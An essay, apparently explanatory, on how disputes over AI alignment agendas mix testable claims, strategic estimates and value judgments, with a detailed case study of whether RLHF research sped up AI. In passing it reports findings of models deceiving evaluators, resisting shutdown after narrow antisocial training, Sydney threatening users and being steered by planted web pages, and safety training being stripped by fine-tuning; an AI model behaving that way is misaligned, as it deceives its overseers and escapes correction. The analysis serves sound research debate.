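# Strategic and Value Judgments in Disputes over AI Alignment Research Agendas

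## What a dispute over an alignment agenda is made of

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. This emphasis matters because a system can behave well in every test its developers run and still pursue unintended goals once it has more freedom to act. People who fear a catastrophe from misaligned AI are mostly worried about future systems that have this fault and enough power to make it fatal.

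An *alignment agenda* is a sustained programme of alignment research with its own methods and measures of progress. Some researchers train models to give answers that people rate highly. Others examine a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers. Still others suppose that a model is already hostile and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Arb Research sorted the field's work of 2025 into about 70 agendas in its yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety*. The boundaries between agendas are not sharp. The work in an agenda may share a method, an aim or, in the reviewers' words, "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

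Nobody can pursue all 70 agendas, because the time, money and computing power used on one are unavailable for the others. The shortage of researchers will not end soon. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would double it in a little under four years. Casper and Mindermann report that revenues from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year and that investment in making AI more capable still outpaces investment in making it safe. Anyone who thinks that only a few years remain has to plan with roughly the researchers who exist now, and so has to argue about what those researchers should do.

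### One agenda and its assumptions

People usually defend an agenda by giving its *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which the research should lead to a safer outcome, including who uses the results and when. The *Shallow review* calls its largest agenda iterative alignment and describes it as nudging base models (models fresh from their first, general training) by optimising their output. Teams at most of the big AI companies do this work, and Arb Research estimates that they include more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense". The implied theory of change is that developers train a model, see what it does wrong, correct it, and repeat the process with the next, stronger model, so that the corrections have kept pace by the time a system could cause a catastrophe.

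What the reviewers print as the theory of change is hardly a chain at all. It is a run of about a dozen conditions, eight of them introduced by the word "assume". In plainer language:

- Present language models are not very dangerous, and models of this kind might grow into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.
- Progress is generally smooth, without sudden jumps.
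- The capabilities that would make a system dangerous are harder to produce than alignment is.
- Training does not produce a "mesa-optimiser", a system that has picked up an objective of its own and searches for ways to achieve it.
- A model cannot easily deceive people successfully at the first attempt, before they have caught it practising.
- The model comes to divide up the world into roughly the concepts that people use.
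- No agent with separate goals arises inside the model as it imitates the writers of its training text.
- Errors in the training data leave room for the model to learn what people really prefer.
- Alignment is a superficial feature, which a fairly light adjustment can supply.
- Training a model towards what its developers want also steers it away from what they do not want.
- Perhaps, too, people can partly read the model's reasoning.

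Outsiders wrote this summary and say they spent about two hours on each entry, and the people who do the work might reject several lines. It is still more useful than a slogan, because a reader can ask what would count as evidence for each condition.

There is already evidence bearing on some of these claims. On the claim that alignment is superficial, Arb Research notes elsewhere in the review that anyone who can download a model can remove its safety training with simple further training. This supports the claim but is not reassuring, because it means that easily added alignment can also be easily removed. On the claim that good training spreads, the reviewers describe experiments in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task also led to deception, harmful advice and resistance to being shut down, though nobody had directly trained it to do these things. Traits seem to be linked,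 so a small amount of training, good or bad, may have broad effects.

An alignment agenda can also depend on smooth progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the iterative approach probably the closest thing to a plausible plan, but criticizes it for relying on unclear assumptions about the final stretch of AI development. Progress would have to be slow enough, and developers would have to coordinate well enough, for people to use weaker AIs to align smarter ones. Experiments on present models can't show how quickly the last few models will follow one another.

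Even how difficult a problem iterative alignment can handle is debatable. The reviewers classify this work as aimed at the "average" case, but their description of the optimistic case includes several of the same conditions: dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, deception is hard at the first attempt, and there are no stable mesa-optimisers. On that reading, the agenda depends on fairly favourable conditions.

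The list leaves out whether the work makes AI more powerful, what else 500 people might do, and how large a chance of failure is tolerable. A critic could accept every condition on the list and still oppose the agenda over any of these.

### Three kinds of claim

A *testable claim* is one that an experiment on existing systems can check before the decision has to be made, such as "This training method reduces false answers in current models." A *strategic estimate* is a factual claim about how the work will affect the world, but no available experiment can settle it in time. An example is "Publishing this method will bring dangerous systems forward by a month." A *value judgment* is a claim about what matters or what risk is worth taking, and facts alone do not settle it.

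The two most common strategic estimates concern *capability spillover* and *timelines*. Capability spillover is the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, useful or profitable, and so brings dangerous systems sooner. The online textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* uses the term "capabilities externalities" for much the same thing, and advises researchers to speed up safety more than they speed up everything else. Timelines are estimates of when AI systems will be powerful enough to be catastrophic if misaligned.

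Whether and when dangerous systems will arrive is a question of fact, and so is whether a given piece of research changes that date, but no experiment can answer either question now. People sometimes call such considerations "non-empirical". The term is imprecise and can mislead people into treating a forecast as a matter of taste that nobody can get wrong.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of fact "trans-scientific" when people can put them to science but science cannot answer them. His main example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Checking that directly would take about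 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

Another of Weinberg's examples is closer to AI catastrophe. Engineers had put the chance of a disastrous reactor accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year, by adding up the failure rates of components. Weinberg distrusted the figure, partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way for a reactor to fail. The rate also couldn't be measured directly. He imagined building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even that impractical experiment would produce only one accident on average if the estimate were right, which is too few to establish a rate. Researchers who try to estimate how far an agenda lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe face the same two problems, and they also lack failure rates for components.

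Weinberg also counted two other kinds of question as trans-scientific. The first is predictions about particular people and single events, which fail because people vary too much. Forecasts of what an AI company will do with a safety result are of this kind. The second is choices of priority within science, which depend on what is valuable, and no measurement can determine that. His term therefore covers two categories that are better kept separate here. His mouse example and single events correspond to strategic estimates, and his priorities correspond to value judgments.

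A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, called the idea useful but argued for a further distinction between questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. Timelines are of the second kind, because if dangerous systems come, everyone will learn the date, though too late to plan by it. Spillover is harder to settle. Nobody can observe the world in which the research did not take place, so even historians of AI will only be able to estimate it.

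Whether a claim is testable in practice also depends on how soon a researcher expects dangerous AI. A four-year study can settle a question for someone who expects it in twenty years, but would finish too late for someone who expects it in three. Two researchers may therefore agree about what an experiment would show but disagree about whether it is worth starting.

### An accounting in percentage points

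To keep the parts of a dispute apart it helps to write them in one line:

N = b·u − d·h − o

N, the net benefit of an agenda, is the number of percentage points by which pursuing it lowers the probability of catastrophe compared with pursuing the best alternative.

| Term | What it stands for | What an experiment on current systems contributes |
|---|---|---|
| b | Percentage points of risk that the results remove if people use them | Evidence that the method works now, from which people must extrapolate to stronger systems |
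| u | Probability that the results are ready and used in time | Evidence on how near the method is to working and what it costs; none on whether companies will adopt it or how long they have |
| d | Days by which the work brings dangerous systems forward | No measurement |
| h | Percentage points of risk added by each day lost | No measurement |
| o | Opportunity cost: percentage points that the same researchers, money and time would remove in their best other use | None, unless someone also tests the alternative |

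The formula is a simplification made for this text. It treats h as the same for every day, though a day lost just before a dangerous system appears may matter far more than one lost years earlier. It also treats the terms as independent, but shorter timelines lower u for nearly every agenda, and work with a large d lowers u for everyone else's research as well as its own.

Suppose a laboratory shows that a new training method halves the rate at which current models lie to their users. People who expect the method to carry over to stronger models should raise b. They can also raise u a little, since the method now exists and has a known cost. The experiment does not measure d, but it may give critics a reason to raise it, because companies can sell a more honest model to more customers. A laboratory success can therefore strengthen both sides of the argument, which may be why such successes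 settle so few disputes.

The term d needs more care than it usually gets. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should regard speeding up AI development as obviously bad. It argues this partly on the grounds that progress compounds, so a slight push early on an exponential curve brings the catastrophe significantly closer. A commenter replied that compounding adds nothing on an exponential curve, and that the date moves by however long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance.

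The commenter is right, and the point holds for more than exponentials. Let C be the level of capability, and let it grow at a speed that depends only on its present level, dC/dt = f(C). A safety result lifts it at one stroke from C₀ to C₀ + ΔC. From there the field follows the same path as before, ahead of schedule by the time it would have taken to cover the distance:

d = ∫ dC / f(C), taken from C₀ to C₀ + ΔC

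For exponential growth, f(C) = kC, this comes to d = (1/k)·ln(1 + ΔC/C₀). If capability doubles every year, a result that lifts it by 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether the milestone is one year off or ten, even though the gap in capability widens over time. Conjecture's worry applies again if the result also changes f, for instance by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away. Then d can grow well past five days, and no experiment shows how many investors one result attracts.

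Both b and d are also meant counterfactually. The *counterfactual impact* of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If another team would have published the same method six months later, the work's spillover is limited to the effect of having that method six months earlier. This is a common defence of safety research with commercial uses, but people who use it sometimes forget that the other team would also have delivered the safety benefit six months later, so b·u shrinks along with d. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds the objection that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. This is a good objection when several teams each justify their own work by saying the others would have done it anyway, but it is much weaker when d covers the whole agenda, as it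 does here.

N can be negative. A commenter on the forum post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* thinks that this is where all the difficulty lies: even worthless safety work does harm, by soaking up attention, and exaggerated results do more by feeding false hope. That seems too strong as a general rule, but nothing in the arithmetic rules it out. As long as lost days add risk (h greater than zero), an agenda comes out ahead only if

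d < (b·u − o) / h

This inequality helps to find a *crux*, a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. If someone thinks every plausible value of d is below the threshold, learning more about d would not change their conclusion. Their crux is another claim, perhaps one about u. A crux can also be far from the subject being discussed. After a long exchange about curves in the comments under Conjecture's post, one participant suggested that the real disagreement was over how strongly alignment researchers feel pulled towards capabilities work by money and prestige. Someone replied that many of them probably feel pulled the other way, by unease at adding to the danger and pressure from their friends to work on safety. A survey could help answer that question in a way that no graph could.

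### Where values come in

The formula depends on value judgments, even though every term in it is a probability or a number of days. The largest is the choice of what counts as a "catastrophe". Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work that prevents large unintended negative effects from future systems, and leaves misuse out of its survey. Casper and Mindermann include misuse, and their priorities include sexual images made without consent and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users in harmful beliefs. By their standards, filtering abuse material out of training data may do a great deal of good. If "catastrophe" means human extinction, the same filter scores close to zero on b. The two sides can therefore disagree about the filter's value while agreeing on all the facts.

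Another such choice is whose losses to count. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how many years of life one safety researcher can expect to save. Its low estimate is 830 years and its median estimate is 5 million. The low estimate starts from 332 billion years of life, equal to 8.3 billion people living another 40 years, so it apparently covers only people now alive. A reader who counts later generations equally would start from a far larger number, and no experiment could show that choice to be wrong. But the life-years at stake account for only a factor of 6 in the roughly 6,000-fold difference between the post's two estimates. The rest comes from guesses, rather than values, about how likely the research is to succeed, how much risk it would then remove, and how many researchers share the credit.

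A larger stake does not by itself favour one agenda over another, either. If a catastrophe is twice as bad, every term in the formula matters twice as much, and N keeps its sign. Values change the answer when gains and losses fall on different people or come in different kinds. An agenda might slightly lower the risk of extinction for people not yet born but hold back a medical system that would help patients this year. Another might make AI easier to control and so give more power to whoever controls it. The probability of catastrophe does not measure the harm to those patients or the loss of liberty, so someone has to decide how much these matter and how large a probability of catastrophe is acceptable for the sake of a benefit. Values also affect how much evidence to demand before relying on an estimate of b, since trusting a method that fails may be much worse than neglecting one that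 works. Philosophers call this inductive risk.

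## RLHF: how much did safety work speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Researchers who feared misaligned AI did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, which later used it to build ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Everyone in this dispute agrees that RLHF made language models more useful, but they disagree about how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of it. Unusually, people on both sides have given numerical estimates.

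### How the method works

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with three more questions. The developer usually begins by paying people to write good answers to sample requests and training the model to imitate those answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and a developer without RLHF could stop there.

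Next, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible under this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Once the reward model is trained, the developer can score any number of answers without paying anyone to read them.

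In the last step the original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one called PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour, so the quantity to maximise is

average r − β · (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how expensive drifting is. If β is too small, the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

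RLHF takes far less computing power and data than the general training that comes before it. General training took 98% of both for InstructGPT, an RLHF model that OpenAI published in 2022. Because RLHF mostly makes it easier for users to use abilities the base model already has, a small amount of work can have a large commercial effect.

The method's obvious weak point is that r measures approval. A model can score highly by doing good work or by doing work that looks good to someone who can't check it.

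### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, defends his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He never thought simple RLHF would be enough, because people often can't judge the consequences of an action, and a model might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. But he expected many remedies to have the same structure as RLHF, in which a model learns from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought even the simple version was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong with it later.

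Christiano's main argument is that basic solutions have to come first. If nobody has built RLHF or seen a speculative flaw in it, it is hard to persuade anyone to work on the flaw, or to know whether it is real. He thinks that safety researchers take weak arguments about future failures too seriously, and that building and studying the system is the way to test them.

He also argues that later methods build on this one. In *debate*, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. In *recursive reward modelling*, AI assistants help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone. Both methods need a way to learn a reward from human judgments that are expensive to collect.

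By Christiano's own account, this second argument has held up less well. In the comments under his post, he says he had expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized member of the GPT-3 family, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He says the most compelling objection to the impact of his work is that, since most of the follow-up methods did not work well even on GPT-3, he could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that suit small models. In the accounting of the previous section, this lowers u (timely use) and raises o (opportunity cost). It also weakens a defence that rests on laying foundations early, although the foundations did get used.

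His third argument is that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because it is a simple idea and companies would have turned to it once they had a commercial reason. In a late 2023 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he calls it "mostly a case of acceleration". One critic replied to the 2023 post that this defence defeats itself, because if others would have done the work anyway, it achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not, it did harm by raising capabilities. Christiano answers that the main effect of anything in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner, and that a negative effect still has to be weighed against the positive ones. He is right that the dilemma is false, but he still has to show that having RLHF a few years sooner helped alignment researchers more than it helped everyone else.

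### The case against

The simplest charge against RLHF is that it made AI profitable. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written when InstructGPT came out, said that people who cared only about capabilities should pay attention, because people rated answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) as highly as those from one with 175 billion. RLHF trains for high ratings, so this result doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one, but customers' ratings matter a great deal to a company selling answers.

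Christiano thought in January 2023 that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix obvious faults. He generally expects safety researchers to add little to capabilities by accident, because they are a small share of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding more people working at the same time brings diminishing returns.

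Critics also say that RLHF covers up problems. A model that no longer says alarming things may still be misaligned, and its makers may feel less need to look for a deeper fix. Christiano replies that researchers can still study the raw behaviour by training models without RLHF, and that they can use RLHF to produce realistic examples of models misleading the people who judge them. He also doubts that leaving surface problems alone would lead anyone to a deep solution, because companies would patch them in cruder ways. That seems right about companies under commercial pressure. Wei Dai later extended the critics' argument beyond RLHF to every safety problem that decision-makers can already see.

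Some critics say that RLHF makes the models themselves more dangerous than imitation does. Experiments can test this claim, and commenters argued over the results of some. One critic cited evidence that training had narrowed a model's range of answers in odd ways. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained that model, text-davinci-002, by supervised fine-tuning, the method the critic preferred to RLHF. Critics also cited an Anthropic paper in which RLHF models were more likely to produce statements about not wanting to be shut down. A commenter replied that sufficiently large base models behaved in much the same way in that paper. Both corrections remove evidence that RLHF is worse than the alternatives, though neither shows that it is safe.

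### Turning $10 billion into weeks

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on LessWrong, Christiano argued with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, about how much RLHF had sped up AI. Habryka opened by claiming that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

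Christiano found the figure unreasonable. He listed other influences on investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, the surprising success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the original release of GPT-3. He said that if each got this much credit, their combined effect would be far more than the variation they were supposed to explain.

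Habryka then showed how he got there. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spend internally. He guessed that this total varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of the variation depends on which products take off:

- 50% of $200–500 billion is $100–250 billion.
- Half of that is $50–125 billion, the part that depends on products.
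- $10 billion is 8–20% of the product-dependent part, and 2–5% of the total.

ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product of recent years, so Habryka thought a share of 8–20% was about right and would not have been shocked by 40%.

Most of the disagreement ended at this point. Christiano had not realised how much Habryka was counting as investment, and he was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. He also withdrew part of his complaint that the causes added up to too much. When causes are independent, it is the squares of their typical effects (their variances) that add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have a typical effect of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

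Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. If four big technology companies had each invested $50 billion in 2023, paying an average salary of $300,000 and spending two dollars on equipment for every dollar of pay, each would have been hiring about 55,000 people, when their whole workforces numbered only 100,000–200,000. He guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. This is a good objection to the dollar figure, but it matters less for the number of weeks, because Habryka had in effect estimated ChatGPT's share of the total, which stays at 2–5% if both amounts shrink in proportion.

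Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He didn't explain how he got these figures, but a guess he made in a different exchange gives similar results. He supposed there that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed progress up by about 3%, because people get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. If extra money has the same proportional effect as extra people, a 2–5% rise in investment would speed progress up by 0.6–1.5%, or two to six days over a year.

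Christiano estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole sped up AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at general intelligence than most AI spending, and so sped it up three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka got the rest by allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies.

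| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | Time by which AI comes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more investment for one year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more investment, not limited to one year | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The ChatGPT release as a whole | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The ChatGPT release as a whole | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

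The last row comes from a footnote that Christiano added later. His "wild" guess is that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he raised the pace of progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which is consistent with his estimate of "a few days". These figures include his part in training early language models as well as RLHF, but exclude what everyone else on the project did, so they aren't directly comparable to Habryka's 8–16 weeks.

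Habryka and Christiano had seemed to be arguing about whether a disaster had happened, but their estimates ended up differing by a factor of about five. Habryka said his figure was not enormously far from Christiano's. All these numbers are still guesses, so the rough agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right.

### Would someone else have done it?

Habryka's estimate for the release applies to safety research only if RLHF made ChatGPT succeed and nobody else would soon have supplied RLHF. He put RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact at half or more. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. In his view, the public reacted as it did because OpenAI had trained the model to talk to ordinary users and made it very easy to try, and because the underlying model was much better than most people realised.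 He thought GPT-4 would probably have closed the gap between what people believed models could do and what they could actually do if ChatGPT had not.

His evidence was a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which he said differed only modestly. Other commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained how OpenAI had trained them. For 002, it had people rate the model's outputs and then trained the model to imitate the best ones. For 003, it used a reward model and PPO. OpenAI may also have used different data for 003, which would make it harder to attribute any difference to the training method. The comparison's relevance also depends on how RLHF is defined, because 002 had already learned from human ratings. Some people use "RLHF" only for training with a reward model and PPO, in which case the comparison measures what RLHF added. But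 if the term covers any training on human ratings that works like reinforcement learning, as others use it, then 002 is itself an RLHF model and the comparison doesn't show how OpenAI would have managed without the method.

Habryka thought that producing enough good dialogues would have been painful, and that RLHF gave finer control, especially over the offensive remarks that had embarrassed the makers of earlier chatbots. Another commenter similarly argued that the two methods might differ little in the quality of their best answers but a lot in the quality of their worst, and that companies worry mostly about the worst answers when deciding whether to launch a product.

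A few weeks later, in February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took Sydney to show what the next best method could do after a few months of work, and he called the result "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

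A commenter on the other side accepted Gwern's account but emphasised its claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, whereas text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. On this reading, Sydney is an example of supervised fine-tuning done badly and provides little evidence of how well the method can work. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would stay far worse than ChatGPT's.

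Gwern pointed out that Sydney could also search the web, and that users steered it by planting pages for it to find. Ordinary benchmarks don't test for this. Sydney therefore differed from ChatGPT in its training method, data quality, web access and developer, and everyone was relying on a guess about the training method. I would not change my view much in either direction on evidence like that. A laboratory could train one base model with RLHF and again with supervised fine-tuning, on the same budget, and have hostile users test both versions. That would do much to settle whether supervised fine-tuning was an adequate substitute.

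It would not show when other companies would have adopted RLHF. Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have done this or something equally good without help from safety researchers. The podcast episode description *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading the creation of ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was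 removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka also objected to how people had defended RLHF. As he remembered it, they told him for two years that RLHF would not matter much commercially and that the work might well not happen without them. He admitted that he might be misremembering the details. If he is right, they only later began arguing that others would have done it anyway. Christiano said he had always thought RLHF would come sooner or later. He attributed the remaining disagreement to temperament as much as evidence, since he tends to think that fundamentals decide how a technology develops, while Habryka sees more contingency. No experiment on RLHF will settle that difference, though the history of other technologies might change someone's view.

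### What a week costs

Even if Christiano and Habryka had agreed on a speedup of eight weeks, they would still have had to decide how much harm it does, which depends on h, the risk that each lost day adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Each week of speedup then adds about 0.04 points. Christiano's highest estimate for ChatGPT, four weeks, raises the risk by 0.15 points, and Habryka's highest, 16 weeks, raises it by 0.62. If RLHF gets half the credit, which is Habryka's lower bound, its share of his 8–16 weeks is 4–8 weeks. The research would then have to remove between 0.15 and 0.31 points of risk to offset the speedup, before counting what else the researchers could have done or the chance that someone else would have done the work. If a year's delay lowers the probability by 10 points instead, all of these risk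 figures are five times as large.

Christiano thinks that speeding up AI by a week did little harm in 2018, because very few people were then doing anything to reduce the risk. Having the public notice AI a week sooner, as it did with ChatGPT, might even have helped, since that attention got more people working on the problem. In a late 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he was less positive. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance, though he did not think this was clear, and he called slower AI development overall quite good. He still saw a benefit in the early alarm. Without ChatGPT, the public might not have become alarmed until GPT-4 or a later model, leaving less time before AI became dangerous.

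Habryka worried more about Microsoft and Google joining the race than about the lost weeks. He considered them less careful than the existing AI laboratories and expected their rivalry to make regulation much harder. There were early signs of what he feared. In early 2023, issue #7 of van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter *Future Matters* reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI products, and that Microsoft had put another $10 billion into OpenAI. (Habryka's $10 billion was a separate figure, for the whole industry.) Another commenter thought regulation could instead become easier, since large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors, and sudden advances frighten voters.

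Slowing AI down now may only lead to a faster jump later, which people in the field call an overhang. Christiano argues that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest when they found out. For the same reason, he would much rather a transformative system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that has already spent heavily has less room to speed up suddenly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he estimated that if AI had been slowed by a year in 2023, the field would later lose half of that delay, or perhaps two thirds, as people picked up the easy discoveries faster. If the same holds in reverse, a 16-week speedup would bring later progress forward by only five to eight weeks.

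This conflicts with the previous section's calculation of d, which assumed that the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability. If there is an overhang, speed also depends on what has accumulated, such as chips, ideas and uninvested money. The calculation therefore overstates the shift in the date if overhangs exist, and by how much is a very difficult strategic estimate. In the same interview, Christiano said that a pause would be clearly harmful if chip manufacturers kept building up stock during it, although he expected that they could not continue doing so without customers.

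A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that it would be better still if people slowed down now and also decided not to rush later. He also doubted that safety work would go better once more advanced AI was available, because reckless people would have it too. He has a point, since the overhang argument assumes a future rush and so depends on the forecast that nobody will prevent it.

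### A rule against raising capabilities

Estimates like these are so uncertain that some researchers would rather not rely on them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that, as a general rule, safety researchers should choose work that makes AI safer while adding as little as possible to its general capabilities.

In an exchange with Christiano, one defender of the rule accepted that what matters in the end is the balance between safety and capabilities. But he argued that researchers deciding what to work on can't calculate that balance reliably and have motives to get it wrong, so a simple rule may produce better decisions than trying to weigh everything. He thought this mattered more as the field grew, because a large field can't depend on every member having good judgment. He cited InstructGPT as a case where an alignment team had brought the danger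 closer, saying it made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and so drew many billions of dollars into the AI race.

The rule's defender defines capabilities fairly narrowly, as abilities that help with almost everything, such as reasoning, planning, prediction and efficiency. In image recognition, accuracy on the standard test ImageNet is a good proxy because it correlates with success on many other tasks. Training a model to withstand deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so the rule allows this work. If such training ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then move on to something else.

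He divides a model's truthfulness into having accurate beliefs, reporting them with the right degree of confidence, and not asserting what it believes to be false. He counts the first as a capability and the other two as safety, so under the rule a researcher should work on honesty and leave accuracy to others.

Christiano objected that this leaves out most of what companies pay for. He argued that unreliability and confident falsehoods were keeping AI out of many products, so fixing them raises the value of AI even if its general abilities don't improve. The defender agreed that safety has commercial value but thought the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He added that if every such effect counted against a project, it would also count against talking about the risk in public, which draws attention and money to AI too. But the defender's own account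 of RLHF provides a counterexample, because he blames InstructGPT for a commercial rush, an effect his narrow definition leaves out.

Christiano's main objection was about quantities. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety with none, where a unit is whatever takes a given amount of labour. He proposed scoring a project by

(safety progress) − X · (acceleration of timelines)

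The two projects are equally good when 10 − X = 1, so the cautious one is better only if a unit of acceleration does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. He thought the real figure was far lower. He roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them considered spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. A field that followed the rule would give up its most realistic approaches in exchange for a very short delay.

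Christiano's calculation assumes that safety progress can be traded for time at a constant rate, which some researchers deny. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of theoretical work that has to happen in sequence, because each idea builds on the last, and also 900 researcher-years of work that many people can do in parallel. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that completes all the parallel work but brings the date forward by two years leaves only 24 years for the sequential work, and the whole effort fails. On this view time is the scarce resource, and giving it up for more parallel work is almost never justified. The figures are invented, and 26 years now looks generous, but the same argument can be made with other figures. Its force depends on how much alignment work has to happen in sequence. Christiano expects most of the useful work to come late, when people can study systems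 close to the dangerous ones, and if he is right, the early years matter less.

He does accept a narrower rule, that safety researchers should not build larger models sooner in order to study their dangers sooner, because the capabilities gain is large and deliberate and most of the research can wait until the models exist anyway. He thinks that safety-minded people have sped up AI mainly through deliberate efforts of this kind, above all training GPT-3, and hardly at all through by-products of safety work. He would also criticize publicity. Anthropic had trained a chatbot extremely similar to ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out and had kept it for research, though it believed that showing it off would help to raise money. On that account, the same method did little to hasten the race when a company used it without publicity. This separates the research from the release, but researchers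 who hand over a method seldom control how the company launches it, so the estimate of d should include the chance of a highly publicized launch from the start.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview he goes further towards the critics than this exchange suggests. He describes alignment as one of a group of technologies that together make AI work, and says that advancing it adds to every other harm AI can do, including the help it gives to authoritarian governments. Someone worried enough about those harms could reasonably oppose alignment research. But he thinks that person should try to remove the other technologies first, since leaving AI unreliable is one of the most damaging ways to keep a margin of safety.

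He also says there that if the only reason to want slower AI were to gain time for alignment, alignment work could never be net negative. This is true of the field as a whole, since a delay doesn't help alignment if nobody works on it, but it is false for a single project that adds little to alignment and leaves every other alignment researcher with a month less to work.

### Measuring the overlap

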